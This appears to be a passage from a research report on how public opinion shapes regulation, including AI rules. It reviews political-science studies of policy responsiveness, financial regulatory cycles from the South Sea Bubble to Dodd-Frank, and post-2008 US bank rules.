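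Soroka and Wlezien found that budgets in the United States, Britain and Canada generally followed public preferences, more closely on some subjects than on others. Budgets are the easiest kind of policy to study this way because legislators must pass one every year and the amounts are easy to compare. A legislature that does nothing about AI keeps its existing rules, so the response to opinion is likely to be slower and less steady for AI rules than for spending.

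### Slow states, and half-kept promises

The American states allow larger comparisons because fifty governments face the same question at the same time. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Lax and Phillips estimated public support in every state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. They found that state policy was highly responsive to public opinion, meaning that states with more support for a measure were more likely to have it. But policy was congruent with public opinion, meaning that it matched what most of a state's residents wanted, only about half the time.

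State policy can track public opinion closely and still often go against the majority if measures need more than 50% support to be adopted. If states adopt a measure only once support passes 65%, for example, a state at 70% will have it and a state at 55% won't. A national majority for more AI regulation is therefore a poor predictor of what any one state will do. Lax and Phillips found that an issue's salience was among the largest influences on how often policy agreed with the majority, along with how professional the legislature was and whether its members faced term limits.

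Caughey and Warshaw (2018), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, studied US states from 1936 to 2014. They scored how liberal each state's public was, using polls on some 300 issues, and how liberal its policies were. A more liberal public predicted a later move toward liberal policy, especially on social issues such as civil rights. Changes in the party in government accounted for only a fraction of this response, so most of it came from officials who stayed in office and adapted.

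That response was gradual. According to MIT News, large shifts in state policy were the sum of small adjustments over many years, and states outside the South responded more strongly. Reforms to the structure of government did not seem to cause the differences.

Suppose that states adjusted their AI rules at such a pace, each year closing a tenth of the gap between the rules they have and the rules their residents want. Three years after a jump in demand for stricter rules, they would have closed 27% of the gap, and after ten years 65%. The one-tenth rate is hypothetical, but with any slow adjustment, states would still be tightening their rules long after concern had stopped rising. That resembles 2025 and 2026, when concern was flat and states kept passing laws. Slow adjustment also makes persistence hard to measure, because rules could keep tightening for a while even after concern began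 to fall.

### Whose opinion counts

All of these studies treat the public as one body. The best-known objection is that politicians listen to only part of it. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) concluded that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence on American policy and that average citizens had little or none.

Gilens collected 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income and recorded whether the proposal became law within four years. Support at the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.94 with support at the 50th and 0.84 with support at the 10th. Because rich and poor mostly want the same things, it is hard to tell which group politicians were responding to when a popular proposal passed.

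One of Gilens's solutions was to keep only the 723 of the 1,779 proposals on which support among low-income and affluent Americans differed by more than ten points. Among these, support from the affluent was associated with a higher chance of adoption (a coefficient of 0.46, where zero means no link), while support from the poor had almost no link to adoption (0.02).

Critics answered in several ways:

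- Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued in 2015 that even where the middle and the affluent disagree, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented only the middle. The two groups differ in how strongly they support a proposal, but they usually agree on which proposals are best and worst.
- Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that getting what you want because richer people want it too isn't influence. Enns's rejoinder, *Reconsidering the Middle*, held that the alignment at both ends of the scale was a fact about the public and not a flaw in his method.
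- Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical model in the 2014 article was prone to understating the influence of middle earners.
- Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that the rich and the middle agreed on more than 90% of proposals and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements. Ninety percent of 1,779 leaves fewer than 180 disagreements, so a 53% record is a lead of about ten proposals, which could easily be luck.

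In the newest and most damaging reply, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that keeping only the proposals with a gap produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. An invented set of bills shows how this can happen.

| Bills | Support, low-income | Support, affluent | Share that become law |
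|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the affluent like more | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| B, which the affluent like more | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| C, which the poor like more | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| D, which the poor like more | 80% | 50% | 35% |

Support among the poor is 30 points higher in B than in A, and success is 15 points higher. The same is true of D compared with C. But across all four rows there is no link, because bills succeed 35% of the time on average whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the poor support them.

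The table does not show whether politicians respond to the poor, because two different accounts fit it exactly. In one, politicians ignore the poor, and a bill's percent chance of passing is 10 plus half its percentage support among the affluent. In the other, the two groups' support counts equally, and the chance is 2.5 plus a quarter of each group's support, plus 15 points if the affluent like the bill more than the poor do.

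Enns showed both halves of the problem with simulations. He generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which the two groups had equal influence and analyzed them using Gilens's method. The typical result was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as in the real data. When he then corrected for the paradox and simulated politicians who followed only one group, both groups appeared to have influence. He concludes that these data cannot show whether policy responds to any particular income group.

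In the corrected analysis of the real proposals, the coefficient was 0.33 for support among the poor and 1.18 for a separate term for proposals that the affluent liked more. As support among the poor rose from 30% to 70%, a proposal's chance of adoption rose from 16% to 25% if the affluent liked it less, and from 38% to 51% if they liked it more. Whether the affluent liked a proposal more or less therefore mattered more than a 40-point difference in support among the poor.

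This looks like an advantage for the affluent. In an exchange published by Gelman (2026), *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman asks whether the political conclusion has changed. Enns replies that the extra chance applies even to proposals that the affluent dislike. Only 17% of the affluent favored cutting Medicare spending by $700 million in 1986, yet the proposal got the extra chance because the poor liked it even less. He doubts that politicians track such differences between groups. If they don't, something else must favor those proposals, such as business lobbies, very rich donors or the politicians' own preferences. Grossmann and Isaac (2022), in *Political Parties and Interest Groups in Unequal Public Influence on Policy Adoption*, added some of the missing evidence by recording the positions of party leaders and advocacy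 groups on each proposal.

The income dispute may matter less for AI than it seems, because neither side's data include anyone like the investors who fund AI super PACs. A household at the 90th percentile of income makes about $155,000 a year, and Enns's example of such a household is two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California.

Business groups matter more here, and Gilens had recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. Enns compared these positions with support among the public as a whole and found that both predicted whether a proposal was adopted. On scales running from 0 to 1, the coefficient was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for groups with mass membership. The difference between the public and business coefficients could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that a push by business groups cancels a push by the public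 about three-quarters as large. Public opinion could then change AI law even if the whole industry opposed it, but the opposition would offset much of the effect. Enns cautions that nobody can know whether this is the true model. The proposals are also all more than twenty years old.

### Toward government action, and away from it

Stimson and colleagues' equations, like Soroka and Wlezien's main one, use a single coefficient for opinion. This builds in the assumption that a swing toward more government and an equal swing toward less move policy by the same amount. The equations' success in predicting policy is therefore not evidence that rising optimism and rising concern about AI have equal effects.

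Gilens's data do show a different imbalance, which favors the status quo. In the figures that Enns reproduces for the 723 proposals with a gap, a change that half of the affluent supported became law within four years about 32% of the time. It needed roughly 84% support for an even chance. If politicians had treated change and no change alike, 50% support would have been enough. By this measure, the independent safety standards that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents backed would have slightly better than even odds, and most AI proposals have much less support.

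In the United States, one veto, one committee or forty-one senators can stop a bill, which makes existing policy hard to change. In a new field with few rules, this protects companies, because worry has to be very widespread before it produces a law. Once a law is in place, optimism has to overcome the same obstacles to repeal it. Any difference between the effects of optimism and pessimism would then depend on what rules already existed, not on whether people were hopeful or afraid. Concern could look weak in the early 2020s and optimism could look weak ten years later, even if the public were equally influential in both periods. Executive orders avoid most of these obstacles.

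Researchers could use existing data to test whether the public gets its way more often when it wants government to act. They could sort the 1,779 proposals into expansions of government, such as aid for college students, and cutbacks, such as the Medicare cuts. Enns did not do this, and his published results combine the two.

### Lawmakers and AI

Researchers have also studied AI policymakers directly. Most of these studies measure what officials pay attention to or how they answer surveys, which are early steps toward a law.

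Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether members of Congress follow the public in talking about AI. He collected 4.9 million public messages on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He then used lists of keywords to sort the messages by whether they discussed AI's economic promise, its ethics or competition with other countries, and analyzed the weekly totals.

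Members of Congress sent about 6.7 messages on AI in an average week, and about 1.5 more (22%) when the number of public messages was one standard deviation above normal. The effect of Congress on the public was tiny, at around 2%. A second method, which allowed the public, Congress and the newspaper to affect one another over several weeks, also suggested that the public influenced Congress. Public messages explained 9% to 10% of the variation in how much attention Congress paid to AI. This is more than might be expected, since Schiff cites a study of 100 policy topics in which Congress did not follow the general public's priorities.

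When Schiff separated the subjects, the link held for AI's economic promise (a 20% rise) but not reliably for ethics (13%) or international competition (4%). He takes this to mean that politicians may listen to the public mainly when it talks about the economy. If concern about AI resembles the ethics messages, this result counts against the idea that fear moves politicians more than hope does. But the evidence that ethics differs from the economy is thin, because 13% isn't far from 20% and a rise that chance could explain may still be real. Congress's attention to ethics also grew from almost nothing to about half of its AI messages in three years, while the public's share grew only from about 5% to 8%, so somebody other than these Twitter users was probably pushing the subject.

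Schiff's study has larger limits. People who used the hashtag were more often enthusiasts and professionals than ordinary voters. A product launch or a scandal may lead both hashtag users and members to tweet more in the same week, and Schiff himself warns against a causal reading. The subject of a message also doesn't show whether its writer is optimistic or pessimistic about AI. The outcome he measures is members' attention to AI, and a member who tweets about it may want to fund it or restrict it.

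An experiment gives better evidence about cause. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Each office received, at random, a story, expert information or only background on the organization, so differences in response can be attributed to the emails. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that stories engaged legislators as well as expert information did.

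The experiment measured only whether an office engaged with the material, so it doesn't show how legislators later voted. But it suggests that the story of an incident, such as a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot, could catch legislators' attention directly, whatever their constituents feel.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* comes closest to measuring a change in officials' opinions. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

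| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's overall effect to 2100 to be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Expect it to be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Want government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who want regulation | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who want regulation | 75% | 84% |

Officials became more pessimistic and more favorable to regulation in the same year. The samples are too large for chance to explain the 18-point rise, and the gap between the parties fell from 32 points to 16. But the officials had already shifted by June 2023, two months before Pew recorded the jump in public concern. They may have been following their voters or reading the same news. These were also stated views from people with little power over AI companies. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed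 to do so.

An experiment with 1,310 people in the EU and the United States tested whether the kind of risk people read about, such as disinformation, job losses or dangers to children online, changes their support for regulation. It was part of a project that also included officials, advisers and lobbyists. Political affiliation and concern for the environment strongly predicted support. This experiment too measured stated support, and its mixed sample is a weak guide to how lawmakers alone would react.

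On votes, the best evidence is still Parinandi and colleagues' analysis of roll calls in state legislatures, which did not include constituents' opinions.

None of these studies estimates the effect of public sentiment about AI on the strictness of AI law. The general studies measure opinion and policy, but their data end before modern AI. The AI studies measure attention, engagement or stated views. A version of Gilens's method could fill the gap. Pollsters have asked about audits, licensing, chatbot limits and pauses since 2023, and a researcher could record which of them became law within four years. For the first questions, the four years end in 2027.

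## Financial regulation in booms and crashes since 1720

Polls on AI show hardly any large rises in optimism, so evidence on how optimism affects regulation has to come mainly from finance, where confidence rises in every boom and falls in every crash. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper covering three centuries, makes the broadest historical case that financial regulation is procyclical, loosening in booms and tightening after crashes.

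### Ten booms that ended badly

Dagher began with the list of the ten largest financial bubbles in Kindleberger and Aliber's standard history. He dropped the Dutch tulip mania as economically unimportant, the French Mississippi bubble as too similar to the South Sea Bubble, and a sovereign debt crisis as a different kind of event. He treated Ireland, Spain and the United States in the 2000s as separate cases, though the list had grouped them, and added the English crisis of 1825.

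He counts weaker supervision, leniency toward weak banks, and subsidies or tax breaks that encourage borrowing as loosening, along with the repeal of laws. A policy is procyclical if it helps credit and prices grow in a boom or restricts credit in a bust, whether or not it is a good policy.

| Crash | Loosening or support beforehand | Response afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1720 | Parliament let the South Sea Company set its own terms for a debt swap | Expulsions, confiscated profits, limits on speculative trading |
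| England, 1825 | Repeal of the Bubble Act | New banking laws from 1826 |
| United States, 1929 | Wider powers for national banks, weak supervision | Banking and securities laws of 1933–34 |
| Japan, 1990 | New financial products, fewer supervisors | New regulator and stricter capital rules, years later |
| Sweden, early 1990s | End of lending and interest-rate ceilings | Closer oversight, but liberalization continued |
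| South Korea, 1997 | Freer foreign borrowing and company lending | Thirteen financial laws |
| United States, 2000 | Limits on investors' lawsuits, a frozen budget for the securities regulator | Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 on auditing and company accounts |
| United States, 2007–08 | No oversight of most private derivatives trades, housing subsidies | A major bank law in 2010 |
| Ireland, 2008 | "Light-touch" supervision, property tax breaks | Reformed central bank with more intrusive supervision |
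| Spain, 2008 | Regional politicians' control over savings banks and land | Savings banks' business moved to commercial banks |

Nine of the ten crashes fit Dagher's pattern, and Sweden's fits only in part. Sweden deregulated quickly, but its supervision did not decay and its government did not overhaul the rules afterward. Dagher suggests that low corruption and strong institutions protected it. By his account, voters or legislators removed leading politicians after eight of the crashes. The exceptions were the crash of 1825 and the dot-com crash of 2000, which left the banks unharmed.

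### The South Sea Bubble

Britain set up the South Sea Company in 1711 to trade with South America, but it did little trade and dealt mainly in government debt. By 1720 it was competing with the Bank of England for the right to take over the rest of the national debt by exchanging its own shares for it. It bribed members of Parliament and offered shares to politicians, and eventually most of the political class, including the king, had a stake. Parliament then let the company set the terms of the exchange, which gave the company a reason to inflate its share price. The price rose from about £120 in January to about £550 in early June.

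In June 1720 Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which required new joint-stock companies (companies owned by shareholders) to get its approval. The South Sea Company had asked for the act because the many new companies were competing for investors' money, though the act looks like an attempt to calm the speculative mania. The attorney general prosecuted three of the new companies, investors panicked, and every company's shares fell, including South Sea's. The South Sea Company's banker had failed by September.

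In the backlash, the House of Commons expelled members who were directors of the company, and Parliament confiscated directors' profits. The chancellor of the exchequer, John Aislabie, lost his seat in 1721. In 1734 Parliament restricted trading in futures and options. It kept the Bubble Act for 105 years and repealed it in June 1825, when many members had money in new speculative companies, and the next panic came within months.

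Parliament passed the Bubble Act before the crash, which counts against the simple explanation that fear produced it. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) puts the act after the crash, but the dates in Dagher's earlier paper with the same main title put it before. Lobbying explains why Parliament passed the act. Public hostility to finance better explains why Parliament kept it, though historians disagree about how much it still restricted companies by the early nineteenth century.

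### South Korea, 1993 to 1997

In the early 1990s, South Korea's growth slowed from 8 or 9 percent a year to just over 5 percent. Kim Young Sam became president in 1993 and responded with a "100-day plan" of spending, easier credit and deregulation. His government amended the Foreign Exchange Management Act to attract foreign money. It freed short-term borrowing before long-term borrowing, which left the country more exposed if lenders lost confidence. It removed controls on credit to the chaebols, the conglomerates that dominated the economy, and in 1994 it deregulated the market for companies' short-term debt. It also turned 24 weak finance companies into merchant banks, most of which moved into risky businesses such as foreign exchange. A state development bank increased its lending by about 20 percent a year.

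In November 1997, during South Korea's financial crisis, the government proposed a bill to merge the financial supervisors into one body, but the ruling party feared the political cost and the legislature did not pass it. The government asked the IMF for help on November 21, and the IMF approved a loan program on December 3. On December 18 voters elected Kim Dae Jung, the first president from the opposition. Eleven days later the legislature enacted thirteen financial bills, very similar in spirit to those it had refused to act on in November.

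South Korea began loosening regulation to remedy slow growth, so public euphoria is unlikely to have caused the first steps. Close ties between officials and the chaebols explain some of the later loosening. The effect of public mood on the tightening is hard to isolate, because the mood, the presidency and the country's dependence on the IMF all changed within six weeks. Some of the December laws also removed restrictions, for example on mergers.

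Japan responded much more slowly. Its share prices collapsed in 1990, and the party that had governed since 1955 lost power in 1993 after a run of scandals. The government did not act decisively on the banks until a second crisis in 1997. Public anger contributed to the delay. Voters hated bank bailouts, so the government could not easily spend money on repairing the banks. A public that wants an industry punished can therefore also slow its reform.

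### Why a competent politician might loosen too much

Most of these histories involve bribery and lobbying. Almasi and colleagues examined whether the cycle could arise without either, using a model in which politicians want both to serve the public and to win re-election.

1. Banks invest their own capital and their depositors' money. They can put some of it into risky new products, and regulation is a cap on that share. Bankers always go up to the cap, because they keep the gains and others bear any loss larger than the bank's capital.
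2. In a recession the products lose value. The loss is small if they are sound and large if they are fragile, and voters cannot see which they are. Public mood is the probability that voters give to "fragile".
3. The best cap is the bank's capital divided by the loss, because the capital then just covers the loss. A higher cap risks a banking crisis, while a lower one gives up profitable investment.
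4. Competent politicians know whether the products are sound, and incompetent ones know only what voters know. Voters see the cap and use it to guess which kind of politician they have.
5. In optimistic times an incompetent politician chooses the loose cap that suits sound products. A competent politician who knows that the products are sound would choose the same cap, and voters could not tell the two apart. So the competent politician loosens further, to the point where an incompetent one, who still fears that the products may be fragile, would not dare to follow.

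Suppose that bank capital is 10% of assets and that risky products lose 20% in a recession if sound and 40% if fragile. The best cap is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, for sound products and 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, for fragile ones. Let the products be sound. The size of the overshoot is:

extra loosening = value of looking competent ÷ expected cost of each extra point of risk, as the incompetent politician sees it

To calculate that cost, suppose a recession has a 10% chance, the products earn 8% in normal times, each unit of money kept in the economy produces another 0.25, and cleaning up a crisis costs 3.75 for each unit that depositors lose. Above the 50% cap, each extra point of risky investment then gains 0.9 × 8% × 1.25, or 0.09, in normal times and costs 0.1 × (1.25 + 3.75) × the expected loss in a recession. Suppose also that looking competent is worth 0.2% of bank assets to a politician. The gains and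 costs below are in hundredths of one percent of bank assets per extra point.

| Chance that voters give to "fragile" | Expected loss in a recession | Gain | Cost | Net cost | Extra loosening | Cap chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 9 | 13 | 4 | 5 points | 55% |
| 10% | 22% | 9 | 11 | 2 | 10 points | 60% |

In both rows, the products are equally sound and the best cap is 50%. Only the mood differs, and the brighter mood doubles the overshoot because the politician must go further to stand out. The result is inefficient because the competent politician knows the right cap but chooses a worse one to look informed. At 50%, a recession costs the banks 10% of their assets, which their capital covers. At 60%, it costs them 12%, causing an avoidable banking crisis.

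After a crash, the same motive leads the competent politician to set a tighter cap. If voters think fragility is 90% likely and the products really are fragile, the politician sets the cap at about 20% instead of 25%. When the public mood turns from hopeful to fearful, the cap falls from 60% to 20%, whereas without elections it would fall from 50% to 25%.

The model also predicts that if voters are very optimistic and the products are fragile, a competent politician will tighten to the correct 25% and voters will recognize the competence. But in Dagher's cases, governments mostly ignored warnings until the crash. Under the model, either those governments were incompetent or the products were sound and the recession was bad luck, but lobbying is at least as good an explanation.

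Almasi and colleagues also say that political polarization, meaning how much weight voters give to party relative to competence, makes the inefficiency worse. Their formula supports this only in part. Some polarization is necessary, because otherwise an incompetent politician would imitate any cap to win votes. Beyond that point, as polarization rises, looking competent wins fewer votes and the overshoot shrinks.

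### Booms without a crash

Dagher chose cases that ended in crisis, so his list leaves out every boom that ended without one. It also has no ordinary years for comparison. If governments loosened financial rules in four years out of five regardless of the economy, about eight of any ten booms would still coincide with loosening. This is a plausible problem here, since seven of the ten crashes came between 1990 and 2008, after a period in which many countries were liberalizing finance.

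Cunha (2020), in *The Financial Regulatory Cycle*, counts thirteen American banking crises between independence and 1933, about one every twelve years, and then none for around half a century. The rules stayed tight through long stretches of prosperity in those decades, so prosperity alone evidently did not loosen them. But Cunha also thinks that euphoria brings deregulation.

Whether a law counts as loosening or tightening can depend on the historian's judgment. Dagher treats the McFadden Act of 1927 as loosening during a boom because it let national banks lend more widely and open more branches within their cities. Cunha lists the same act as a restriction because it prohibited banking across state lines.

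Indexes of financial regulation avoid some of these problems by scoring every country in every year. *Political Booms, Financial Crises* (Herrera, Ordoñez and Trebesch, 2014) uses one that runs from 0 to 21, with higher scores for stricter rules. In emerging economies, the average score fell from 7.3 to 5.9 over the five years before nine major crises, and none of 36 banking crises followed a significant tightening. But in advanced economies the index rose before crises, the opposite of Dagher's pattern.

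That result doesn't refute his cases, because the index ends in 2005 and misses the last years before the American, Irish and Spanish crashes. The index may also miss the kind of loosening Dagher describes in Ireland, where the central bank's staffing costs rose throughout the boom but supervisors didn't use their powers. Still, the claim that booms loosen rules in advanced economies rests mainly on case histories.

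Herrera and colleagues also tracked government popularity in 62 countries from 1984, using a risk-rating firm's yearly score of government stability. In emerging economies, the score rose by 54% on average in the five years before severe crises. A rise of typical size over three years was associated with an increase in the yearly chance of a banking crisis from 3.7% to 8.3%. In advanced economies, popularity tended to fall before crises.

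In one theory, a government in an emerging economy gains popularity from a credit boom and loses it by regulating, because voters take regulation as a sign that the boom was unsound. Weak governments therefore let bad booms continue. In the model of Almasi and colleagues, by contrast, the competent politician is the one who loosens too much. The data fit the first theory only loosely. A one-point tightening on a 21-point scale of regulation was associated with a 0.16-point fall in popularity on a 12-point scale, and most of the link lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for worldwide trends. Moreover, the popularity score measures a government's general strength, not how people feel about banks.

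Evidence on the years after a crash is more consistent. Abiad and Mody (2005), in *Financial Reform*, found that banking crises set liberalization back, while balance-of-payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign money, spurred it. Some new governments loosened regulation and others tightened it, so voters replace a lax party with a strict one less consistently than Dagher's cases suggest. Early reforms also made later ones more likely, so loosening can speed up without any change in public mood.

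*Financial crises and liberalization* (Saka, Campos and colleagues, 2019) covers 94 countries from 1973 to 2015. Governments tightened rules after crises, but liberalization returned to its earlier level within a decade, though this was less clear in the European Union. If public mood had also recovered by then, the worldwide result would mean that almost none of the tightening outlasted the pessimism. The Bubble Act, which lasted 105 years, and the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking in the United States from 1933 to 1999, are therefore unusual. Historians tend to remember laws that last for generations, so the best-known examples are not representative.

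### Mood, profits or lobbying

Dagher's simplest explanation for the cycle is that voters and politicians share investors' mood. If everyone believes that finance has become safer, even an honest politician will see less need for costly rules. Some American data fit this explanation. In the General Social Survey, confidence in banks was high around the repeal of Glass-Steagall and again at the height of the housing boom, and it collapsed after the crash of 2008. But people can have confidence in banks without wanting looser rules. No polls exist for the older episodes, so historians infer the public mood from share prices and speeches, which show what investors and politicians felt.

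There is better evidence for the influence of industry money. Historians attribute both the passage of the Bubble Act and its repeal mainly to private interests. In the decade before Congress limited investors' lawsuits in 1995, the largest American accounting firms and their professional body gave about $17 million in campaign contributions. Congress passed that law over President Clinton's veto.

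Governments also had financial needs that did not depend on public optimism. Britain wanted to restructure its debt in 1720, and Japan and Sweden relaxed their rules partly because they had deficits to finance.

Public mood and lobbying may also work together. Dagher suggests that politicians choose to associate with bankers in a boom, when it benefits them, and keep their distance after a crash. If so, lobbyists are always pushing, and public mood determines how far politicians give way. This is close to the limited claim that public opinion restrains politicians only when enough people care.

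Dagher compared countries with their own past in four World Bank surveys between 2001 and 2011 and found that governments tightened regulation more after crises that cost taxpayers more. Voters' anger could explain this, but so could the larger number of faults that an expensive crisis exposes. VoxEU's *Financial crises and the dynamics of financial de-liberalisation* supports a third explanation, that governments reverse course briefly to relieve the pressure of the crisis itself. Saka leaves the role of changing public sentiment, and how it interacts with lobbying and elections, to future research, and there is still no direct test of whether public mood drives financial regulation.

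### What is different about AI

In most financial booms, investors' profits and public confidence rose together, so nobody can tell which of them loosened the rules. AI has had an investment boom without public enthusiasm, and the US government still loosened its AI rules in 2025. This suggests that profits and lobbying, rather than public mood, were the cause, although the change of president could also explain it.

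In 2004, near the height of the housing boom, the federal regulator of national banks loosened regulation by overriding state laws against predatory mortgage lending. The December 2025 order against state AI laws has a similar purpose, but the public was far more pessimistic when it was issued.

The model of Almasi and colleagues fits AI poorly. In it, when voters are very pessimistic, a politician who loosens rules should look well informed, since only someone with good private information would take the risk. Yet most Americans with an opinion on President Trump's handling of AI disapprove of it. They may think he is serving the industry, a possibility the model leaves out.

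There were also few AI rules to repeal. Financial deregulation usually meant removing limits that had stood for decades, whereas a government can keep AI regulation loose by not writing rules or by stopping others from writing them. An index of existing rules would miss many of these decisions.

The largest difference between AI and finance is that AI has had no crash. Some AI incidents have been deadly, but none has brought down a government or cost taxpayers as much as a banking crisis does. American states tightened their AI rules anyway, while governments have seldom tightened financial rules without a crash. The states' changes were also mostly modest, whereas the laws that followed financial crashes often rebuilt the whole system of supervision.

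A collapse in AI companies' share prices might not lead to tighter regulation of AI itself. After the dot-com crash, Congress passed strict rules on auditors and company accounts because accounting fraud had hurt investors, but it did not respond by regulating the internet. If AI shares crashed, legislators could likewise tighten the rules on lending and accounting without regulating AI models. A closer equivalent of a banking crisis would be an accident in which an AI system caused large losses to people who had not chosen to take the risk.

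## American bank rules after the 2008 crisis

Gallup has asked Americans every year how much confidence they have in banks, so the regulatory cycle since 2007 can be studied more closely than those around older crises. The table's second column shows the share who answered "a great deal" or "quite a lot". The third averages that share across the 14 institutions that Gallup asked about every year, such as the military, the schools and Congress, which helps separate distrust of banks from distrust of institutions in general. Both columns come from Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

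| Survey | Confident in banks | Average of 14 institutions | Bank rules that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2007 | 41% | 32% | Light supervision before the crisis |
| June 2009 | 22% | 36% | First reform proposals |
| July 2010 | 23% | 34% | Dodd-Frank Act |
| June 2012 | 21% | 34% | JOBS Act loosens some rules for companies that sell shares |
| June 2015 | 28% | 32% | Limits on banks' own trading take effect |
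| June 2018 | 30% | 33% | Congress frees about two dozen banks from stricter supervision |
| June 2020 | 38% | 36% | Regulators finish loosening the trading limits |
| June 2023 | 26% | 26% | Silicon Valley Bank fails; regulators propose higher capital |
| June 2025 | 30% | 28% | Regulators lower a capital requirement for the largest banks |
| June 2026 | 28% | 27% | The lower requirement is in force |

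Confidence in banks fell by 20 points between 2007 and 2012 while the average for all institutions rose slightly, so the crisis hurt confidence in banks in particular. By 2018 banks were only three points below the average, and by 2020 they were above it. Confidence in almost all institutions then declined, and Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports a 2026 average one point above the record low. General distrust therefore explains more of banks' 28% today than it did of their 21% in 2012.

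Trust in banks has fully recovered in many other countries. Gallup's *Trust in Banks Recovers Nearly 20 Years After Crisis* (2026) reports that in the 25 countries the crisis hit hardest, a median of 63% of people trusted their banks in 2025, a new high. The United States is one of several countries where confidence is still below its pre-crisis level, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Survey* (2026).

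### Dodd-Frank on paper and in force

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The act put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, including higher capital requirements and yearly stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Its Volcker rule barred banks from trading for their own profit. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), moved many trades in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets) into supervised clearinghouses, and required regulators to limit bonuses that reward dangerous risks.

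The Dodd-Frank Act left regulators to write most of the detail. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, counts 400 rules and 87 studies that it required. The act ran to 848 pages, compared with 37 for the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933. By its first anniversary, regulators had missed 104 deadlines. The Volcker rule took effect on July 21, 2015, five years after Obama signed the act. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, blames lobbying for that delay.

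Regulators never adopted limits on bankers' bonuses. Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, regards bonuses as a substantial cause of the crisis. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still paid $5.33 billion in bonuses. Limits proposed in 2011 would have required the largest banks to hold back part of their top executives' bonuses for years, but each bank's board could largely decide which traders were covered. Regulators circulated another version in 2016, and the Trump administration later shelved the project. Democratic appointees had already let it stall for six years, so the change of president explains why the project ended but not the earlier delay.

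### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

Congress first loosened financial rules in April 2012, only 21 months after Dodd-Frank, when the JOBS Act exempted younger companies from a costly audit requirement dating from 2002. The act applied to companies that sell shares, and banks' own rules loosened later.

Agencies eased oversight before Congress did. While the 2018 bill was still in the Senate, The New Republic reported that the CFPB's acting director, Mick Mulvaney, had frozen or dropped investigations of financial companies and delayed rules on payday loans.

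In May 2018 Congress passed a law that raised the asset threshold for stricter supervision, in stages, from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee estimates that the change exempted around two dozen banks. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards to individual banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but he expected it to do so sparingly. He also noted that Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen within the newly exempt range. Members of both parties voted for the law.

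Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, failed on March 10, 2023, less than five years after Coffee warned about banks of this size. Two more banks in the same range, Signature and First Republic, failed within two months. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but it also found that the looser standards and less assertive supervision after 2018 had made the bank harder to supervise.

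In July 2023 regulators proposed raising capital requirements by about 16% in total for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The industry campaigned hard against the plan, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced a milder version, with an increase of 9% for the largest banks. Regulators had adopted neither version by the end of 2025. In November 2025 they instead reduced the capital that the largest banks must hold against their total assets, a change the Federal Reserve had first proposed in 2018. The reduction took effect in April 2026. In July 2025 Congress cut the cap on the CFPB's funding by nearly half.

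The 2023 proposal is an unusual case of regulators trying to tighten rules without a change in public mood. Public confidence in banks was 27% in 2022 and 26% three months after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The government had guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, so few ordinary customers lost money. Congress passed no major banking law in response to the failure.

### How much survived

The next table scores Dodd-Frank's main bank provisions as they stood in mid-2018. A provision scores 1 if it was in force much as Congress intended, 0.5 if regulators or Congress had weakened it, and 0 if it did not exist. The scores are rough judgments based mostly on Coffee's account.

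| Provision | Position in mid-2018 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter supervision of large banks | Threshold five times higher | 0.5 |
| Stress tests | Banks below $250 billion no longer had to run their own | 0.5 |
| Volcker rule | Smaller banks exempt, looser version proposed | 0.5 |
| CFPB | Fewer banks covered, car-loan rules repealed, weaker enforcement | 0.5 |
| Clearing of derivatives | In force, though some banks traded through foreign subsidiaries | 1 |
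| Limits on bonuses | Never adopted | 0 |

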